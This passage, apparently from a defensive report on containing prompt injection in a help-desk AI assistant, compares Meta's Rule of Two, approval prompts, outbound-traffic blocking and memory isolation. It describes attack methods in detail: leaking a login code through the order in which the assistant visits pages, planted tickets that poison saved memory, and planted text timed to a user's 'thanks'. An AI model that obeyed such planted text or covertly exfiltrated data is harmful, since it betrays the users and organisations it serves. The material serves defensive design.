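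Such checks still let a little information through, because an attacker can learn from which addresses the assistant opens. An attacker could publish ten pages, one for each digit, and have the assistant open them in an order that spells out a login code. With N prepared pages and k visits, the attacker can distinguish Nᵏ messages, so ten pages and six visits are enough for any six-digit code. Limiting how many pages the assistant opens from one site slows this leak, and removing its web access while it holds private data prevents it.

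### Applying the Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two allows an unsupervised session only two of the three properties in this table. To follow it, the help desk could split its assistant into three kinds of session:

| Session | Untrusted input | Private data | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions from tickets and internal files | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sends email using the staff directory and official manuals | No | Yes | Yes |
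| Researches public web pages and drafts public guides | Yes | No | Yes |

The first session must also not display outside images, because a browser communicates with an outside server when it loads one. Maria's original request needs all three properties, since the assistant has to read tickets, use internal files and email Tom. Under Meta's rule, the request therefore requires a person's approval or some other reliable check.

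Persistent memory can undermine the split between sessions. If a session that reads tickets saves a note, and a session that is supposed to contain no untrusted text loads it, text from a planted ticket has reached the second session. Each kind of session therefore needs its own memory, or the software has to keep treating the note as untrusted.

The rule is easy to apply and requires no new software, but the assistant can still give a false phone number in the first session and publish one in the third.

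### Asking a person to approve

A confirmation prompt pauses a tool call until someone approves it. The prompt should show the actual recipient, text and attachments from the tool call, because a summary written by the model could repeat the attacker's explanation. Approving should require pressing a button rather than typing in the chat. In the attacks on Gemini, the planted text made the assistant wait for an ordinary "thanks" before it acted. An attacker could also make a model treat a "yes" to one question as permission for something else.

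The weakness of approval prompts is approval fatigue. Suppose an employee gets 40 prompts a day and one in 2,000 is malicious. On average, a malicious prompt appears once every ten working weeks, and by then the employee may be approving requests without reading them. An attacker can worsen this by having the assistant request many harmless actions before the harmful one.

Reducing the number of permission prompts helps. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that running its coding tool in a sandbox cut these prompts by 84% in internal use, because most commands could no longer do harm outside the sandbox. At the help desk, the assistant needs approval to email a new outside address, change access rights or delete anything, but not to search or write drafts.

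Even a careful person can check only what the approval prompt shows. A request that the browser makes while displaying an answer never triggers one. Maria might also approve an email containing false instructions for Tom's laptop, since she didn't know the right ones when she asked for help.

### Can injection be fixed, or only contained?

According to SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that injection may never be fully solved at the model level, because current architectures can't reliably separate data from instructions. The centre contrasts this with SQL injection, which developers can prevent by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent, so the centre advises companies to design systems that limit the damage when an injection succeeds. OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully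 solved.

The argument that prompt injection can be fixed rests on how quickly scores have improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. If models keep improving, successful injections could become rare enough that many companies would treat them like other small risks, even without proof that they are impossible.

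A perfect score on 129 scenarios doesn't prove that a defence stops every attack. If one scenario in a hundred were vulnerable, a random set of 129 would contain no vulnerable ones about 27% of the time. The test also leaves out attacks that no tester has thought of yet, which matter most. PYMNTS described an earlier attack success rate of 1% against Anthropic's browser extension as a meaningful risk.

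For now, it is safer to rely on containment for any assistant that combines private data with text from strangers. Better models still help, because they make each attack less likely to work and leave fewer for the other defences to stop.

### Matching defences to harms

Blocking outbound traffic works against data theft because stolen data has to leave the company to reach the attacker. It does not prevent false answers, refusals or wasted computation. A false answer only has to reach the employee's screen, as genuine answers do. A refusal sends nothing out, and wasted computation takes place on the provider's machines.

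In the table, "strong" means that a well-configured defence blocks most routes to the harm by design, and "partial" means that it makes the harm less likely or blocks only some routes. These ratings are judgements based on the evidence above. They are for a company that applies the plan and approval rules to saving memories and shared files as well as to sending email.

| Harm | Document store | Model | Plan of tool calls | Outbound traffic | Human approval |
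|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked data | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Unintended actions | Partial | Partial | Strong | Only actions that contact outsiders | Partial |
| Instructions saved in memory | Partial | Partial | Strong | Only instructions fetched from a server | Partial |
| Spread through generated text | Partial | Partial | Partial | Only spread to other organisations | Partial |
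| Wrong answers | Partial | Weak | None | None | Weak |
| Refusals | Partial | Weak | None | None | None |
| Wasted computation | Partial | Weak | Partial, by limiting tool calls | None | None |
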